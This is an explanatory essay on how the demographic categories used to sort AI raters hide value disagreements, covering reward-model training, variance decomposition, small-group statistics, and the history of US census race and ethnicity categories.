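# How Demographic Categories in Rater Pools Limit the Value Disagreements AI Alignment Can Measure

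## Raters, categories and disagreement: the background

Companies that build AI systems rely on human judgment to train and test their models. They pay or invite people to read a model's answers and decide which of two is better, how good an answer is on a scale, or whether it is safe. These people are called raters (some papers call them annotators), and all the raters a team recruits for one dataset or evaluation make up its rater pool. Some teams also ask raters about themselves and group them by demographic categories, such as age band, gender, ethnicity or country. These labels let a team report, for example, that older raters judged an answer more harshly than younger ones, rather than only that raters differed.

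### How ratings become training

A language model first learns to predict the next word. Its developers then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, which helps but is not enough. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, so developers next turn to raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines how this works in practice, using the public documents of six model families. Two early cases show the usual process.

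OpenAI and Anthropic both discarded some information about their raters before training began. For the models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor scored four to nine answers from 1 to 7 and ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, which gave up to 36 comparisons for nine answers, and threw out the ties. Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose between two possible replies at each turn, and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and ignored the strength of the rest, so a firm preference and a moderate one counted the same.

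The pairs then go into a reward model, a second model that engineers fit to human preferences so that it can score outputs. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is 50% when the two scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Engineers adjust the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible, a procedure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes step by step. The reward model then stands in for the raters. It scores the language model's answers, and training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well.

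Chalkidis describes how developers increasingly get part of this feedback from other AI models, which they prompt with written principles. People still provide much of it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists three jobs for the company's crowd workers: choosing between outputs, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour.

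In safety evaluation, raters may judge a single reply rather than compare several. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google experiment in which raters were shown 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. For each conversation, they marked the chatbot's last reply Safe, Unsafe or Unsure on 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and political references. An optional survey asked for their gender, ethnicity, education, age group and native language, and they could choose "Prefer not to answer" for any question. Google researchers later released ratings of this kind as the DICES dataset.

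### One reply and ten raters

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her 81-year-old mother can no longer live alone. She asks whether it would be wrong to move her mother into a care home and keep working full time. The chatbot replies that it would not be wrong, and that she is entitled to put her career first. Ten raters score this reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (fully acceptable), and six give it a 5 while four give it a 1.

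A majority vote turns this into "acceptable", and the four vanish. The average is 3.4, which looks like lukewarm approval, an opinion that none of the ten holds. Now sort the same ten ratings by who gave them:

| Sorted by | Group | Gave 5 | Gave 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All ten raters | 6 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Gender | Women | 3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| | Men | 3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Age | Under 40 | 4 | 1 | 4.2 |
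| | 40 and over | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Has cared for an ageing relative at home | No | 6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| | Yes | 0 | 4 | 1.0 |

Sorting by gender recovers nothing. Sorting by age brings part of the split back, as a gap between 4.2 and 2.6. That gap is between-group disagreement. The rest stays inside the age bands, where one younger rater objects and two older ones approve, and is within-group disagreement; statisticians have a formula for dividing the total variation between the two. The last sorting recovers everything, but hardly any team would think to ask raters whether they had nursed a parent. (Real ratings never fall out this neatly. The point is only that the ratings do not change from row to row.)

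Ten raters is also more than usual. Aroyo and colleagues give the typical number of ratings per conversation as one, or three to five, and they collected 40 to see what smaller numbers miss. Three raters drawn at random from the invented ten could be any of 120 possible trios. In 40 of these, the majority verdict flips to "unacceptable". In 24, all three raters agree, so the dataset shows a consensus even though the pool is split six to four.

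Training a reward model on every individual choice instead of the vote still averages the raters' preferences, though less obviously. Say the ten raters compare the chatbot's reply with a second one, which urges the daughter to look first for ways to keep her mother at home, and again divide six to four. On that pair alone, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best with a score gap of about 0.41 in favour of the first reply. The gap would be the same whether six raters firmly preferred the first reply and four firmly preferred the second, or all ten were close to indifferent and each had a 60% chance of picking the first on any given day. This is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the formula as an assumption about social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one, as soon as raters differ.

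### Error, ambiguity and values

The table isn't enough to tell why four raters gave the reply a 1, because at least three quite different reasons could explain that score.

Some of the four raters may have made mistakes, perhaps because one was tired at the end of a long session and another read the scale backwards. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) defines error as a rater's failure to follow the instructions.

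Or the task may have been unclear. "Acceptable" might refer to the chatbot's advice or to its brisk tone, and the instructions do not specify which. The conversation also leaves out whether the mother wants to move. Harvey and colleagues call the first problem ambiguity (the instructions give too little information) and the second impossibility (the item gives too little information), and they separate the two because they need different fixes. In both cases, each rater fills in the missing information alone, so the raters end up answering different questions.

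The raters who gave the reply a 1 may also have understood the task and believe that a daughter owes her mother care at home. This would be a value disagreement, a difference in ratings that comes from what people hold important rather than from a mistake. If all ten raters were well rested, the instructions were rewritten, and the missing facts about the mother were added, there would be fewer errors and misunderstandings, but the raters who put family duty first would still give the reply a 1.

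Related terms in the literature are all somewhat broader than value disagreement. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation error from human label variation, but the second term covers real ambiguity as well as differing values. Harvey and colleagues also include beliefs and assumptions in subjectivity. A rater might give the reply a 1 because she believes that care homes neglect their residents. She may want the same things for the mother as the other raters do, but disagree with them about a fact.

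It is seldom possible to tell these cases apart from ratings alone, because different causes can produce the same score. High agreement does not guarantee that raters understood the concept, since they can all misread it in the same way, as Harvey and colleagues point out. Comparisons have a similar weakness. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rater's choice between two answers does not determine how much that rater valued caution and how much concision.

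To tell a conviction from a random slip, a team has to go back to the raters. It can give the same person the same item some weeks later, on the assumption that only a conviction will repeat. Few teams do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported such a check. The check can also miss repeated errors, since a rater who misread the instructions in March may misread them the same way in June. Some answers also depend on context without being careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that stable attitudes and context-dependent responses need different treatment, and discusses the objection that the repeated ratings needed to separate them cost too much at the scale of commercial training.

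A team can also ask annotators why they disagreed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, subjective differences, and cases where both answers were right. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside differences that were not real conflicts, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, but these usually reflected different interpretations of the comment, which are not in themselves differences in values.

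Tabulating ratings by group does not remove the difficulty. Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus* that the sources of disagreement interact, and that people from different groups may resolve the same ambiguous wording in systematically different ways. If older raters picture a grim institution when they read "care home" and younger raters picture serviced flats, their ratings can differ by age without any difference in values. Raters can also disagree without any gap between groups. In the invented table, the two rows for gender match exactly, although the pool is divided.

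Instructions can also make a value disagreement disappear from the data. If the ten raters get a rulebook that fails any reply ranking career above family, all ten might mark such a reply 1 even though nobody's values have changed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose raters were told to follow their own opinion instead of an outside rubric. Without instructions of that kind, raters' values have little room to show up in the data.

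### What has to happen before a group difference is visible

Whoever designs the rater form determines which groups can be compared. In the invented pool, a form that asks only for gender and age allows comparisons by those two traits, but not by the one that would have explained the split. The answers also have to stay attached to the ratings and reach whoever uses them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit 2,667 annotation tasks from research papers of 2018 to 2025. Papers described how they recruited raters for 90.4% of the tasks, but often left out the raters' social and demographic background. The researchers may have collected that information, but later readers can't use it to compare groups if it wasn't reported.

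Then someone has to recruit enough people in each category. Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing from survey practice by defining the population the ratings should represent and then recruiting to quotas. A quota sample fills set numbers for the chosen categories, often in census proportions, which keeps the pool from consisting mostly of whoever signs up fastest. It does little for small groups, though. In a census-shaped pool of 100 raters, a group that makes up 2% of the population gets two places, and the average of two people's ratings is very weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. The problem is worse for intersectional groups, whose members share several categories at once, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. Four age bands, two genders and five ethnicities make 40 such groups, so 100 raters spread evenly would put only two or three in each. In a 2023 conference talk covered in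 AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), Lora Aroyo said that the usual three to five raters per item are far too few to detect demographic effects.

Finally, analysts merge demographic answers, usually because the groups are too small. They may combine several ethnicities as "other" or divide ages into two bands. Suppose the two older raters who liked the chatbot's reply are 43 and 48, and the three who objected are 62, 66 and 71. With a cutoff at 40, three of the five older raters object, against one of the five younger ones. With a cutoff at 60, all three older raters object, against one of the seven younger ones. Moving the cutoff turns a moderate difference into a stark one, though the raters and their ratings are the same. Three raters are too few to support a conclusion, and an analyst who tries enough cutoffs will usually find one that looks dramatic. Merging can just as easily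 hide a difference.

The three choices also limit one another. Even with broad recruitment, researchers cannot analyze a category that the form left out, and the detail in a form is lost if the analysis merges its answers into two groups.

### Why developers want disagreement on record

For a long time most teams would have seen the four objectors as noise to clean out of the data. Pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems reflect or serve differing human values instead of one average, gave teams a reason to keep such disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions: a model may lay out the range of reasonable answers, take on a particular perspective when asked, or give its answers in the same proportions as a chosen population. All three need some record of how people differ.

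Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, insist that any claim of successful alignment state whose preferences define success, and they use a hypothetical case to show why. Two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. In one group 80% choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts that half the population will choose A, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points on each group.

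A developer with ratings by group would catch that mistake at once if the developer had asked raters which of the two groups they belonged to, recruited enough people from each, and analyzed them separately. If the groups differed instead by religion, or by whether they had cared for a sick parent, a table by age and gender might show no problem. How much of people's disagreement about values can a rater pool sorted by demographic categories reveal, and how much do those categories hide?

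## What a grouping can and cannot show: the statistics

For any set of ratings and any way of grouping the raters, the total variation is exactly the sum of the variation between groups, which the grouping captures, and the variation within them.

### Splitting the variation in two

Variance is the usual measure of how spread out ratings are. Take each rating's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. If Y is a rating and G is the group of the rater who gave it, the law of total variance is:

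Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|G)] + Var(E[Y|G])

The left side is the variance of all the ratings. On the right, Var(Y|G) is the variance inside one group, and the E in front averages it over the groups, weighted by group size. This term is the within-group disagreement. E[Y|G] is a group's average rating, so the last term measures how far the group averages lie from the overall average, which is the between-group disagreement. The two terms always add up to the total, so any variation that isn't between the group averages is inside the groups.

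Suppose half of all raters hold a value that makes them score the harm in a reply at 4, while the other half score it at 2. The average is 3 and every rating is 1 away from it, so the variance is 1. Suppose the raters also fall into two demographic groups of equal size. If half of each group holds the value, both groups average 3, and comparing them reveals none of the disagreement. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other hold the value, the groups average 3.4 and 2.6. Each group average is 0.4 from the overall average, and 0.4 squared is 0.16, so the grouping accounts for 16% of the variance. The other 84% is disagreement between raters in the same group.

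Because of the squaring, the captured share drops quickly as the groups become more mixed:

| Raters holding the value, by group | Group averages | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 4.0 and 2.0 | 100% |
| 90% and 10% | 3.8 and 2.2 | 64% |
| 80% and 20% | 3.6 and 2.4 | 36% |
| 70% and 30% | 3.4 and 2.6 | 16% |
| 60% and 40% | 3.2 and 2.8 | 4% |
| 50% and 50% | 3.0 and 3.0 | 0% |

A category has to separate the two camps about 85 to 15 to capture half of their disagreement. Among the ten raters who judged the care-home reply, gender captures none of the variance, while age captures 17% with the cutoff at 40 and 64% with the cutoff at 60.

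A small share can go with a gap that most people would call large. In the 70/30 case the averages differ by 0.8 on what might be a five-point scale. A team that reports the gap will make the groups sound far apart, and a team that reports the 16% will make them sound nearly alike, and both are right about the same ratings. (Researchers have other measures too, such as the group association index, which compares agreement inside a group with agreement between its members and outsiders.)

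Differences within groups reflect careless answers as well as hidden values. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the raters in the example were that inconsistent, with one in four switching between 2 and 4 by chance on a second try, the 70/30 grouping would capture 8% of the variance instead of 16%. Even a perfect sorting by value would capture only 50%. A low share might therefore mean that the categories miss what people care about or that the ratings are noisy, and a single round of ratings isn't enough to tell which.

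### Merging a small group into a large one

Say a subgroup makes up 5% of a category. Its members call an item unsafe 90% of the time, and everyone else in the category does so 30% of the time. The rate for the whole category is:

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 30% = 33%

A 60-point gap has shrunk to a 3-point difference. Nobody can recover the individual raters' objection rates from the 33% either, because the figure would be the same whether every rater in the category had a 33% chance of objecting, or half objected 6% of the time and half 60% of the time.

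The captured share measures how much of all disagreement a category accounts for, but it is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable to the subgroup. Separating the subgroup from the rest captures less than 8% of the variance within the category, because 5% of the raters can't contribute much to an average over everyone. Judging whether the reply is acceptable to the subgroup requires the 90% figure.

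Even if the form recorded the detailed answers, an analyst could undo the merge only if the category included enough members of this subgroup to analyze separately. A category with 40 raters would contain two on average, and about 13% of the time it would contain none.

### Few raters, many cells

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, studied 5,002 raters who had judged whether online comments were toxic. Only 23 of them identified as non-binary. Suppose the true rate at which non-binary raters call a certain comment toxic is 50%, and 23 of them judge it once each. The 95% margin of error is:

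1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 23) ≈ 0.20

The margin of error is 20 points either way, so the observed rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many raters, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 384 raters.

Comparing groups is harder still, because with 23 raters in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 29 percentage points. If one group's true rate were 40% and the other's 60%, a standard significance test would detect the difference only a little more than a quarter of the time. Finding no significant difference between groups this small is therefore very weak evidence that they agree.

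Orlikowski and colleagues found the same instability when they trained models to predict individual raters' labels. Their basic model's accuracy score for non-binary raters had a standard deviation of 6 points across repeated runs, compared with about half a point for men and for women.

Having each person rate more comments helps less than it seems, because a strict rater tends to be strict across comments. Raters in that sample judged about 22 comments each, so 23 people would supply roughly 500 ratings. If two ratings by the same person correlate at, say, 0.2, the standard correction from survey statistics divides that total by 1 + 21 × 0.2, or 5.2, leaving the equivalent of about 97 independent ratings. At that correlation, the 23 people could never supply the equivalent of more than 115 independent ratings, however many comments they judged.

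Crossing categories quickly makes the groups smaller. Adding three levels of education turns the 40 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity into 120, and adding six religions makes 720. Suppose an ethnic group is 2% of the population, half of them women, and spread evenly over four age bands. In a rater pool that matches the census, the women in one of those age bands make up 0.25% of raters. To include 100 of them, a team would have to recruit 40,000 people.

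With many cells, some will look unusual by chance. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real difference. If no cell really differs, an analyst who compares each of 40 cells with the rest of the pool should expect two false positives, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, if the tests are independent. Repeating this for each of the 24 safety questions that Aroyo and colleagues used would take 960 tests and produce about 48 false positives.

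The captured share has the same problem. If we assign 100 raters to 40 cells at random, the cells will on average "capture" 39/99 of the variance in their ratings, or about 39%, even though the labels mean nothing. With one rater per cell, the figure is 100%. A large share from a fine grouping therefore means little until we compare it with the share from shuffled labels. Orlikowski and colleagues included this kind of control in their experiment by reassigning raters to groups at random.

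They also applied the best-known remedy for false alarms, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 40 tests the threshold becomes 0.125%, and the margin for 23 raters grows from 20 points to about 34. The correction reduces false alarms, but more real differences go undetected.

Partial pooling is a gentler method that Xu and Jurgens find common in models of individual raters, and analysts can also use it for groups. The model estimates all the groups together and pulls each estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with few raters. This makes the estimates for small groups more stable, but a small group that really is unusual will look more ordinary than it is.

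### When group averages mislead

Even with plenty of raters in every cell, it's easy to draw the wrong conclusion from group averages. The classic demonstration comes from Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), who used the 1930 US census. About 10% of foreign-born people aged ten and over were illiterate, against 3% of those born in the country, which gives a correlation of +0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. Across the 48 states, however, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born people and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.526. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native population was more literate. (Robinson's state data contained errors, but the corrected figure, about −0.46, is still negative.)

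Anyone who took the state figures as a description of immigrants would have reached the opposite of the correct conclusion. This mistake, inferring what individuals are like from figures about groups, is called the ecological fallacy. Robinson traced it to the fact that a state's totals give the number of residents who are foreign-born and the number who are illiterate, but not the number who are both.

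Robinson also showed that merging areas usually makes the group correlation stronger. The correlation of −0.526 across the 48 states became −0.619 across nine large regions. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for regions. The same could happen with raters. If average harm scores are higher in countries with more religious raters, religious raters don't necessarily give higher scores than secular raters in the same country. Grouping the countries into a few world regions could make the misleading pattern look even stronger.

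Annotation research often uses the term more loosely, to mean assuming that a person matches their group's average. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example that white annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is. In the 70/30 example, someone who assumed that everyone in the first group held the value would be wrong about three people in ten. Group labels may still improve guesses about individual ratings, but that has to be tested separately.

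Simpson's paradox is a related trap, in which a difference that holds inside every subgroup reverses when an analyst merges the subgroups. In 1973 the graduate school at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, yet most departments slightly favoured women. Two of the six largest departments, with figures from Wikipedia's *Simpson's paradox* (2012), are enough to show how this happens:

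| | Men: applied | Men: admitted | Women: applied | Women: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| Department F | 272 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| Both together | 1,097 | 48% | 449 | 25% |

Women did better in both departments and much worse overall, because three quarters of the women had applied to the department that rejected nearly everyone. An unbalanced rater pool can produce the same reversal. If most of the older raters come from a country where people of all ages are lenient, older raters can look more lenient than younger raters in the combined figures, even if they are stricter than the younger raters within each country.

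### How many raters per item

A pool may contain hundreds of people and still give each item only a few ratings. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), from Google, reports that the customary three to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. It also reports that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if a team strikes a good balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item.

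Both claims come from a simulation in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which compared two imaginary models. For each item, the program drew a set of probabilities for the possible ratings, based on real datasets such as DICES, and used them to generate both the human ratings and model A's output. Model B's probabilities had added noise, so A was the better match by construction. The researchers then varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item to see when a significance test would identify A as better.

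The best design depended on whether the comparison used majority votes or the full spread of answers. In the version based on DICES, with a noise level of 30%, comparing majority votes took 1,000 ratings and worked best with a single rater on each of 1,000 items. Comparing the full spread took only 500 ratings and worked best with 80 raters per item. The advice to use more than ten raters per item therefore applies to teams that care about the spread, including anyone trying to measure value disagreement, while a team that only wants the majority verdict does better with more items.

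Still, 500 ratings at 80 per item cover about six conversations. That may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but six conversations can't represent the range of subjects people disagree about. The researchers also note that they haven't validated the simulation on new ratings because their lab couldn't afford to collect them.

An earlier related study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common metrics. Both studies treated the ratings on each item as if they came from a new set of anonymous raters. In real datasets, the same people rate many items, so their rating habits carry over from one item to the next.

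Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Using a part of DICES in which 123 raters had all judged the same 350 conversations, they resampled whole people, keeping each person's ratings together. On one measure of the spread of answers, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100, with the total held at 1,000 ratings. They tried nothing above 100, so the best number may be higher. In a dataset of toxic comments, the same few people had rated comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches together raised the number of ratings needed to compare majority votes from 500 to 2,500. Ignoring who gave which rating had made the data look more informative than they were.

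All these numbers are for telling two models apart with one undivided rater pool. The 2026 follow-up leaves demographic subgroups to future work. As a rough guess, if one pool needs at least ten raters per item, a team that wants the same reliability within each group needs at least 20 raters per item for two groups and at least 400 for 40 intersectional groups.

### Four ways a disagreement goes unseen

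A real value disagreement can be missing from a table of group averages for four different reasons:

| Reason | What happened | What the table looks like | What could reveal the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asked | The form left out the category that divides the raters | It has no rows for the groups that differ | Asking the raters a new question |
| Merged | The form or the analyst put a distinct subgroup into a broader category | The category's average is close to that of its largest subgroup | The detailed answers, if the form collected them |
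| Too few people | The group has its own label but hardly any raters | The group's figure has a huge margin of error, or the analyst has left it out | Recruiting more people from the group |
| Cutting across | People with the same label hold different values | The group averages are close together, with wide variation inside each group | Each person's own ratings, or direct questions about values |

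The reasons can overlap. For instance, the care-home disagreement divided each gender in the same proportions and also correlated with an experience that hardly any form covers. Other disagreements may not correlate with any label, if they come from convictions that people of every background hold or reject. In that case, adding demographic questions won't help.

When a study finds no gap between groups, recruiting more raters helps show whether the sample was too small or the disagreement is within the groups. If the groups really differ, a larger sample shrinks the margins of error enough to detect the gap. If each group is split in the same way, their averages stay close however many raters join. Most cases will lie in between, like the 70/30 example, where the grouping accounts for 16% of the disagreement and the other 84% is within the groups.

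On a fixed budget, using finer demographic categories often leaves too few raters in each. Splitting a 5% subgroup out of a category of 40 raters gives a group of two. Adding a demographic question to the form also multiplies the number of groups, and an analyst who finds too few raters in them will usually merge them again.

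## The historical record: US census race and ethnicity categories from 1790 to 2026

The US government combined many groups into single categories long before AI companies began recruiting raters. Americans of Lebanese or Egyptian descent, for instance, have counted as white in federal statistics for decades, so a team that copies the federal categories onto its rater form can't compare them with other white raters. Officials had reasons for this and for nearly every other census label, from dividing seats in Congress to enforcing civil-rights law, but hardly any of those reasons had to do with what people value.

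| Year | Decision | Effect on who could be counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | White males, white females, all other free persons, slaves | Free Black people had no column of their own |
| 1820 | "Free colored persons" | Free Black people gained one, by age and sex |
| 1850 | "Mulatto" | People of mixed Black and white descent gained a label |
| 1890 | "Quadroon" and "octoroon" | Two finer labels, for one census only |
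| 1930 | "Mexican" as a race, no more "mulatto" | Mexican Americans gained a label for one census; people of mixed descent lost theirs |
| 1960 | Many households fill in the form themselves | People began to choose their own category |
| 1970 | Hispanic origin question for a 5% sample | Hispanic Americans became countable nationwide |
| 1980 | Hispanic origin question for everyone | Local counts of Hispanic Americans became possible |
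| 2000 | More than one race allowed | Multiracial people became countable |
| 2024 | New federal standard, not yet in any census | Middle Eastern and North African people would leave "white" |

### Seats in Congress, then race science

The first census categories came out of a bargain over political power. The Constitution apportioned House seats by counting all free people, three fifths of the enslaved, and no "Indians not taxed", so the federal marshals who took the census had to record who was free. *Counting Race* (Mandapat, 2025) lists the 1790 categories as free white males, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. Marshals also counted free white males under 16 separately from older ones, to show how many men could work or fight.

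In 1790, census marshals recorded nearly 698,000 enslaved people. The apportionment formula counted three-fifths of them, which added about 419,000 to the population that determined their states' House seats. The marshals counted just under 60,000 "other free persons" in a single column, without age or sex, because the formula didn't require those details.

In *Shades of Citizenship* (2000), the political scientist Melissa Nobles traces the census category "mulatto" to a dispute over whether Black and white people belonged to separate species. Josiah Nott, an Alabama physician who thought they did, claimed that people of mixed descent were less fertile and died younger, and he wanted figures to prove it. In 1850, senators debated a longer set of questions about ancestry but added only the "mulatto" label. By 1870, the Census Office was telling census takers that "important scientific results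 depend upon the correct determination of this class."

For the 1890 census, Congress wanted Black ancestry recorded in fractions. Enumerators had to write "black" for people with three quarters or more "black blood", "mulatto" for three eighths to five eighths, "quadroon" for one quarter, and "octoroon" for one eighth or any trace. Someone with 11 Black great-great-grandparents out of 16 fell between the definitions of black and mulatto, though an enumerator was unlikely to learn that much about a person's ancestry. The Census Office published totals of 105,135 quadroons and 69,936 octoroons but warned that they had little value, and it never used either label again.

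Whether the census recorded someone as mulatto depended on the enumerator. Enumerators counted about 2.05 million mulattoes in 1910 and 1.66 million in 1920, while the Black population as a whole grew. The drop of nearly 400,000 probably occurred because different enumerators classified similar-looking people differently, not because people left the country.

In 1930, the Census Bureau stopped counting people of mixed white and Black ancestry separately. It told enumerators to record them as Negro, however small their share of Black ancestry. From then until 2000, nobody could use the census to compare people of mixed descent with anyone else.

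The 1930 census listed "Mexican" as a race for the first and only time. Immigration from Mexico had grown quickly in the 1920s, and so had the campaign to restrict it. Enumerators were told to use the label for people born in Mexico, or with parents born there, unless they were "definitely" white or of another listed race. They recorded about 1.4 million people as Mexican. Families who had lived in New Mexico since before it joined the United States were mostly still counted as white, however much they had in common with the newcomers.

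The Mexican government and Mexican American organizations objected to the loss of the label "white." US law at the time let only white immigrants and those of African descent become citizens, so the change could have made Mexican immigrants ineligible. The Bureau relented, and in 1940 its enumerators again recorded most Mexicans as white. This protected their legal position, but the race tables no longer counted them separately, which later activists regretted.

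### From the enumerator's eye to the respondent's pen

Through the 1950 census, enumerators usually decided a person's race by looking. Studies of that census found that enumerators introduced errors, and in 1960 the Census Bureau began mailing forms for households to fill in. By 1970 it relied on the mail for most of the country. The Bureau wanted cheaper and more accurate answers to all its questions, not just the one about race, but the change meant that racial categories now recorded how a person, or whoever in the household filled in the form, saw that person's race, rather than how a stranger saw it.

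The effect was largest for American Indians. Their number rose from about 793,000 in 1970 to 1.36 million in 1980, a 72% increase that births alone can't explain. Many people who had been recorded as white, or had called themselves white, now reported a Native identity.

Which label is more useful, the race others perceive or the race a person reports, depends on the research question. Researchers studying how landlords treat tenants need to know what race the landlord perceives, while those studying attachment to a community need to know how the tenant identifies. The two often match, but a rater who identifies as Native American and is usually seen by strangers as white may have had few of the experiences an analyst has in mind when comparing Native American and white raters. Rater forms normally record only how raters describe themselves.

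### How "Hispanic" became a category

By the late 1960s, the official classification of Mexican Americans as white had become a problem for Mexican American activists. They needed figures showing that their communities were worse off to secure federal anti-poverty money and protection under the new civil-rights laws. The census had only rough substitutes, such as counts of Spanish surnames in five southwestern states, which left out Puerto Ricans in New York and Cubans in Miami.

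The Nixon administration had the Census Bureau add a question on Spanish origin to the 1970 census so late that it reached only a 5% sample. In 1976 Congress ordered agencies to collect figures on Americans of Spanish origin or descent, and in 1980 the Bureau asked everyone the question.

*Making Hispanics* (2014), by the sociologist G. Cristina Mora, describes how "Hispanic" became a single category. Mexican Americans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans lived in different regions, had different politics and did not usually think of themselves as one people. Three sets of organizations still had reasons to group them together. Activists could speak for a national constituency instead of a regional one, Census Bureau officials needed a label that critics of the 1970 count would accept, and Spanish-language broadcasters could offer advertisers a single large market. The activists and broadcasters then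 helped the Bureau persuade people to use the label in the 1980 census, and they used the resulting totals in their own work.

Mora finds that the category "Hispanic" gained support partly because it was vague. Nobody settled whether language, ancestry or culture made a person Hispanic, so each organization could define the group to suit its purpose. A precise definition would probably have driven some organizations away. The vagueness also makes it hard to infer people's values from the category, because its founders had brought together people who agreed that being counted was useful but did not necessarily share other values.

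The philosopher Ian Hacking called this kind of process "making up people" in a 1986 essay of that name. He argued that some kinds of people come into existence along with the categories for them. Unlike quartz crystals, people learn how others classify them and change how they act and describe themselves. The classifiers then have to revise the category to fit, a cycle Hacking later called a looping effect. "Hispanic" seems to have worked partly like this. Once there were Hispanic television networks, business associations and voting statistics, someone from a Cuban family in Miami had more reason to feel connected to someone from a Mexican family in Texas.

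By 2011, the Hispanic category had been on every census form for three decades and had given people a common label, but most of them did not think they shared a common culture. *When Labels Don't Fit* (Taylor, Lopez and colleagues, 2012) reports a Pew Research Center survey of Hispanic adults from that year. In it, 51% said they usually described themselves by their family's country of origin, and 24% said they usually used "Hispanic" or "Latino". When asked about culture, 69% said Latinos in the United States have many different cultures rather than one.

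### Directive 15

In the 1970s, federal agencies had to monitor discrimination in schools, jobs and housing, but they used different lists of racial and ethnic groups. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a common standard in 1977, soon known as Directive 15. It set out four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a Hispanic category for people "regardless of race".

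OMB wrote that the categories "should not be interpreted as being scientific or anthropological in nature" and that nobody should use them to decide who qualified for a federal programme. It wanted "compatible, nonduplicated, exchangeable" data, so that one agency could add its figures to another's. A record-keeping standard can work well for this purpose even if the people in a category have little in common apart from a risk of discrimination.

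Officials had to negotiate the boundaries of the 1977 federal categories. An earlier draft put people from the Indian subcontinent in the white category. The Association of Indians in America asked for a change because members who faced discrimination would have had no figures to show it, and OMB moved people from the subcontinent to the Asian or Pacific Islander category. People from the Middle East and North Africa stayed in the white category. If they had had an equally well-placed lobby in 1977, the federal definition of "white" might have been different for the next half-century.

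The directive also required agencies to report people of mixed descent under a single category, whichever "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". The choice therefore depended on how neighbours saw a person as much as on how the person identified.

### More than one race

By the 1990s, parents of mixed-race children were campaigning against that last rule because they had to choose one parent's race over the other's on school forms. Some campaigners wanted a separate "multiracial" box. Civil-rights organizations feared that it would reduce the counts of existing groups and weaken the statistics used in discrimination cases. In 1997 OMB rejected the box but let people mark more than one race, starting with the 2000 census.

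The same revision separated Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders from Asians. Native Hawaiians had made up only about 3% of the combined category, so nobody could learn about them from its averages for income or college attendance. OMB also considered a category for Arab or Middle Eastern Americans, but its supporters could not agree on whom it should include, and OMB left the matter for further research.

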